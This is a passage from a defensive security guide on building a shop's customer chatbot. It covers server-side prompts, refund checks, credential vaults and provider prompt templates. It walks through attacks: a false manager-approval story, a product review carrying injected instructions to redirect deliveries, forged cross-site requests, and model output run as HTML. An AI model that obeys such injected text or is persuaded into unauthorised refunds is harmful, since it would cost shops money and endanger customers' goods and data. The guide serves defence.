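The browser also attaches a cookie containing a session identifier, a long random string that the server issued when the customer logged in. The server looks up the string in its own records to identify the customer. Customers can edit the cookie, but they would have to guess another valid string to pass as someone else.

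The server does the rest:

```js
app.post("/api/chat", async (req, res) => {
  const customer = await findCustomerBySession(req);
  if (!customer) return res.sendStatus(401);

  const { message } = req.body;
  if (typeof message !== "string" || message.length > 2000) {
    return res.sendStatus(400);
  }

  const history = await loadHistory(customer.id);
  const text = await runAssistant(customer, [
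    { role: "system", content: systemPrompt },
    ...history,
    { role: "user", content: message },
  ]);
  await saveHistory(customer.id, message, text);
  res.json({ text });
});
```

The server reads only `message`, so it ignores any system message, invented reply or new tool that a visitor adds to the request. The function `runAssistant` sends the messages to the provider with the shop's key, runs any tools the model calls and returns the final answer. The browser receives only that answer.

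Browsers attach cookies automatically, so another website could try to send a message as a logged-in customer. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes how a forged request like this could plant false information in an assistant's memory and affect a later conversation. Fernhill can prevent this by checking which site each request came from and setting the cookie so that browsers don't send it with requests from other sites.

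The most important change is in the refund function:

```js
async function issueRefund(customer, orderId, amount) {
  return database.transaction(async (tx) => {
    const order = await tx.lockOrder(orderId);
    const total = (order?.refunded ?? 0) + amount;
    const problems = [];

    if (order?.customerId !== customer.id) problems.push("wrong customer");
    if (typeof amount !== "number" || !(amount > 0)) problems.push("invalid amount");
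    if (total > order?.paid) problems.push("more than the customer paid");
    if (total > 200) problems.push("needs staff approval");

    if (problems.length > 0) {
      await logRefusal(customer.id, orderId, amount, problems);
      return { refunded: false };
    }
    await tx.recordRefund(orderId, amount);
    return { refunded: true };
  });
}
```

The model supplies the order number and the amount, but the server supplies `customer` from the login. If the tool also had a parameter for the customer's number, an attacker could get the model to fill in another customer's number.

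The $200 limit now applies to the total refunded on an order, so a customer can't get around it by splitting a large refund into smaller ones. Without the lock, two $150 requests arriving together could still exceed the limit, because the server could check both before recording either refund.

Fernhill can leave the $200 rule in the prompt so that the assistant explains the policy correctly. Staff approve larger refunds on a separate page, after logging in. OWASP recommends using separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. If the staff want an assistant too, it should therefore have its own tools, and the customers' assistant should have no tool for approving anything.

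### A $950 refund on another customer's order

Suppose customer 118 logs in and asks for a $950 refund on order 5307, which customer 642 placed. The money would go to customer 642's card, so the two may be working together. Customer 118 has read the prompt and convincingly claims that a manager has already approved the refund.

The server identifies the sender as customer 118 and passes the message to the model. The model treats the story as true and outputs a request to run `issue_refund` for order 5307 and $950. The refund function finds that the order belongs to customer 642 and that $950 is above the limit. Either problem alone would stop the payment. The function logs both and returns only a message that no refund was made, because a more detailed error could confirm that the order number exists.

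If customer 118 persuades the model to try again with $150, the function still rejects the request because the order isn't theirs. But the model might tell them that the money is on its way, so the page should show each refund's status from the shop's own records.

The function that looks up orders needs the same ownership check. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a public chatbot that looked up any order number a user typed, without checking whose order it was. It gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details. The order numbers had fixed letters and six digits, so there were at most a million, and the chatbot didn't limit how many a person could try.

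### What each step prevents

| Step | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The server accepts only a message | Replacing the prompt or adding tools | Persuading the model in the chat |
| The server keeps the history | Forging earlier messages | Misleading text that is already in the history |
| The server identifies the customer | Claiming another identity in the chat | Using a stolen login |
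| The server holds the provider key | Copying the key from the page | Running up costs through the chat, unless the server limits usage |
| The refund function checks each request | Refunds on other people's orders or above the limit | False claims about the customer's own order |

A customer can still misuse their own permissions. If they falsely claim that a $40 lamp arrived broken, the order is theirs and the amount is below the limit, so the function issues the refund. The false stories that worked on the simulated airline could work here too. Code can check some of the facts, such as whether the courier delivered the lamp, but not whether it was broken. Fernhill could require customers to return the item before refunding them. It could also limit each customer to, say, $300 a year in refunds without review, because someone with ten large orders could otherwise collect up to $2,000.

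Indirect injection is harder to stop because the attacker acts through a customer who has the right permissions. Suppose Fernhill adds a tool for changing a delivery address, and an attacker posts a tent review containing instructions for the model to change the address to the attacker's. When Anna, a customer, asks about the tent she ordered, the model reads the review and requests the change. The ownership check passes because the order and the session are both Anna's, and Fernhill sends the tent to the attacker.

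Fernhill could require a confirmation outside the conversation. Ordinary code would display the new address next to a button, and the server would change the address only after Anna clicked the button. This still depends on Anna reading the address before she clicks. Fernhill could also remove the model's access to the address tool whenever it is reading reviews.

Narrow tools limit what an attacker can do with an injected instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert assistant as a test application. Its only tool fetched any web address the model supplied. The server could reach an administration system that outsiders couldn't, so an attacker could try to make the model delete users there. In one version, the system prompt listed the permitted addresses, and a planted review claimed that the list now included an administrative one. The seven models they tested differed substantially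 in how easy they were to manipulate. A safer tool would accept only an event number, and ordinary code would build the address from it.

The page should also display the model's answers as plain text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration in which the chat page of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, treated the model's answer as HTML, so code in the answer could run in the browser and read the user's login token. At Fernhill, an attacker could post a review intended to make the model write such code in another customer's chat.

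### Keeping credentials away from the model

Fernhill's refund system needs a key for its card payment processor, but the model doesn't. Ordinary server code can add the key after the checks have passed. This is harder for agents that write and run their own programs, because a program that contacts an outside service normally has to hold the key.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a credential vault designed for such agents. The agent's program names a connector, which is a stored connection to one service, and sends its request without a key. Software outside the program adds the key only if the request is going to the address registered for that connector.

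The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, using connectors for GitHub and for FRED, an economic database. They looked for the keys in places where a program might find them, including 20 environment variables and 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three services that return exactly what they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a key to a request going to the wrong destination.

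All 16 scored tests had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the program had no key, and none of the searches found one. Requests to OpenAI failed for lack of a key, which suggests that the vault didn't reuse GitHub's key elsewhere.

The request to FRED failed because the vault put the key in a header, whereas FRED expects it in the web address. Nothing leaked. That total doesn't include this failure because the researchers scored whether connectors worked separately from whether they were secure.

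The evaluation is a useful check that the vault's basic functions work, but it is weak evidence of how well the vault resists attack. Kenney and colleagues work for the company that makes the vault, and they chose the tests themselves. They didn't run a prompt-injection benchmark or test redirects, which could send a request to a different address.

They also estimated how much the vault reduces eight threats, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales from 1 to 5. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the scores for indirect injection and excessive permissions fell less, from 25 to 12 and from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is plausible because an agent that can't see a key can still use it for anything the service allows.

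### Prompts stored by a provider

A developer who doesn't want to run a server can store the prompt with a provider. Firebase (2025), Google's platform for building applications, introduced server prompt templates for this purpose. The page sends a template's ID and the values for its blanks, and Google's server builds the prompt from them. The template can restrict those values, for example by requiring a story's topic to be 2 to 40 characters long.

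Storing a template doesn't by itself stop a visitor from sending a prompt of their own. In May 2026, Firebase (2026) announced a template-only mode to prevent this. According to Firebase's *Enforce template-only mode*, Firebase AI Logic, the service that runs the templates, then returns a 403 error for any request that doesn't use one. The mode doesn't block other ways of calling Gemini in the same project. It does block older versions of an application that still send their own prompts.

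Templates protect the prompt's wording better than they protect the conversation. Firebase's *Multi-turn interactions with server prompt templates* explains that code on the user's device keeps the history, which the server inserts into the template, so developers should assume that a visitor can forge the history. The device also runs the tools and can send its own definition of a tool's parameters, which overrides the template's.

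The values can also cause trouble. One template in Firebase's documentation includes an instruction to give the customer a 5% discount if `isVipCustomer` is true, and that value normally comes from the user's device. Firebase can check that the value is either true or false, but not that the customer is really a VIP. The template can't look this up because, as Firebase notes, templates have no direct access to the project's database.

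Firebase also offers App Check, which tests whether a request comes from the genuine application. According to Firebase (2026), developers can make its tokens strictly single-use from May 2026, so an attacker who intercepts one can't use it again. A dishonest user can still send requests from the genuine application, so the refund function still needs its own checks. Templates would suit a Fernhill feature that writes packing lists, but refunds need a server that can read the order records.

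OpenAI has also let developers store a prompt and refer to it by ID, but it plans to end this service on 30 November 2026. It tells developers to move their prompts into application code, where colleagues can review changes. That has to be server code, or the prompt will be back in the browser bundle.

### Short-lived tokens for voice

Voice assistants often connect the browser directly to the provider to reduce delays. The developer's server can keep the main key out of the page by requesting a short-lived token from OpenAI and giving that to the browser. A stolen token is much less useful than a stolen key because the token soon expires.

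A visitor may still be able to replace the prompt. The developer can attach session settings, including the prompt, to the token, but according to the documentation in OpenAI's JavaScript library, these settings "can also be overridden by the client connection".

OpenAI's *Realtime API with WebRTC* describes a second method, in which the developer's server starts the session and the browser never receives a token. But the browser still gets a channel for sending events to OpenAI, and the API's `session.update` event changes a session's settings. Developers should test whether their page can use this event to change the instructions. OpenAI now lists this interface as legacy, and OpenAI's *Changelog* shows a newer Live API, whose rules may differ.

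In a voice session, the model's tool requests can also arrive in the browser, which passes them to Fernhill's server. The server can't tell whether the model or the customer wrote a request, but this doesn't matter because `issueRefund` runs the same checks on both.

### When server code leaks

Some frameworks let developers write browser code and server code in the same project, so one wrong import can put a prompt in the bundle. Next.js supports a safeguard called `server-only`. If a file containing the prompt starts with this line, the build fails whenever browser code tries to use the file:

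```js
import "server-only";
```

Code can also leak from a correctly built server. In December 2025, the developers of React, a popular library for building web pages, disclosed such a flaw in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55183). It affected Server Functions, which a page can call but which run on the server. If one of an application's Server Functions converted an input to text in a certain way, an attacker could send a specially designed request and receive the source code of these functions.

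A prompt or key typed directly into one of those functions could leak this way, but secrets that the program read from environment variables while running were not exposed. Fernhill should therefore keep its keys in server-side environment variables, install security updates promptly, and make sure its refund checks would still work if someone read the code.

### Models on the visitor's device

Some features have to keep their prompt in the page. Chrome's Prompt API lets a page use a model that runs on the visitor's own computer. Fernhill could use it to help customers write product reviews:

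```js
const session = await LanguageModel.create({
  initialPrompts: [{
    role: "system",
    content: "Turn the customer's notes into a short, polite product review.",
  }],
});
const draft = await session.prompt(notes);
```

A customer can read and change this prompt, but has little reason to. The feature works on the customer's own notes, contains no secrets and produces a draft that the customer could have written by hand. Changing the prompt would affect only their own draft.

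The model's output should never give a customer new permissions. Fernhill shouldn't refund a lamp based on a browser model's judgment that it is broken, because the customer can skip the model and send the answer they want. Likewise, a model in the browser can warn customers that a review sounds abusive, but the server has to block it.

Firebase can combine both approaches by running a model on the device when possible and using Google's servers otherwise. This option has been available for web applications in Chrome since October 2025. Server prompt templates don't support this setup yet, so the prompt has to be in the page even when Google's servers answer. Template-only mode would block those requests to the servers.

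### Checks before release

A developer can check most of this in an afternoon. The first step is to add a unique marker such as `FH-7Q2` to the system prompt, build the site and search the finished files:

```bash
grep -rlE "FH-7Q2|issue_refund|sk-[A-Za-z0-9_-]{20}" dist/
find dist/ -name "*.map"
```

The first command lists files that contain the marker, the tool's name, or text that looks like an OpenAI key. It searches any source maps in the folder and code that the site loads only after a click. The second command lists the source maps, which the developer should keep off the public server. Neither command would find an encoded prompt.

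Next, the developer should open the network panel and send the assistant a message. The request should contain only the customer's words and the session cookie, and the response should contain only the answer. The data the page receives when it first loads is also worth checking, since that is where Open WebUI exposed its prompts.

The developer can then copy the request and add a system message that tells the model to answer every question with one unusual word. If the assistant answers with that word, the server is accepting instructions from the browser. A normal answer doesn't prove that the server ignored the added message, because the model may have received it but not followed it. The developer can find out from the server's record of the messages it sent to the provider. With Firebase's template-only mode, a request that supplies its own prompt should produce a 403 error.

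GitHub's code-scanning rule can find places where a visitor's words enter the system prompt. It traces data through the source code, so the developer doesn't have to think of an attack first.

The refund function needs its own tests, which don't require a model. The developer calls the function directly as customer 118:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| $40 on their own $60 order | Refund |
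| $150 on their own $400 order, then another $150 | Refund, then refusal |
| Two requests for $150 on that kind of order at the same moment | One refund |
| $70 on their own $60 order | Refusal |
| $40 on customer 642's order | Refusal |
| $950 on customer 642's order | Refusal, with both reasons in the log |

If any check finds a provider key, the developer should create a new one, switch the server to it and revoke the old one. They should then look through the account's usage for requests the shop didn't make. If the prompt is exposed, the developer can remove it from the page, but should assume that someone has a copy and check whether any of its rules are still enforced only by the model.
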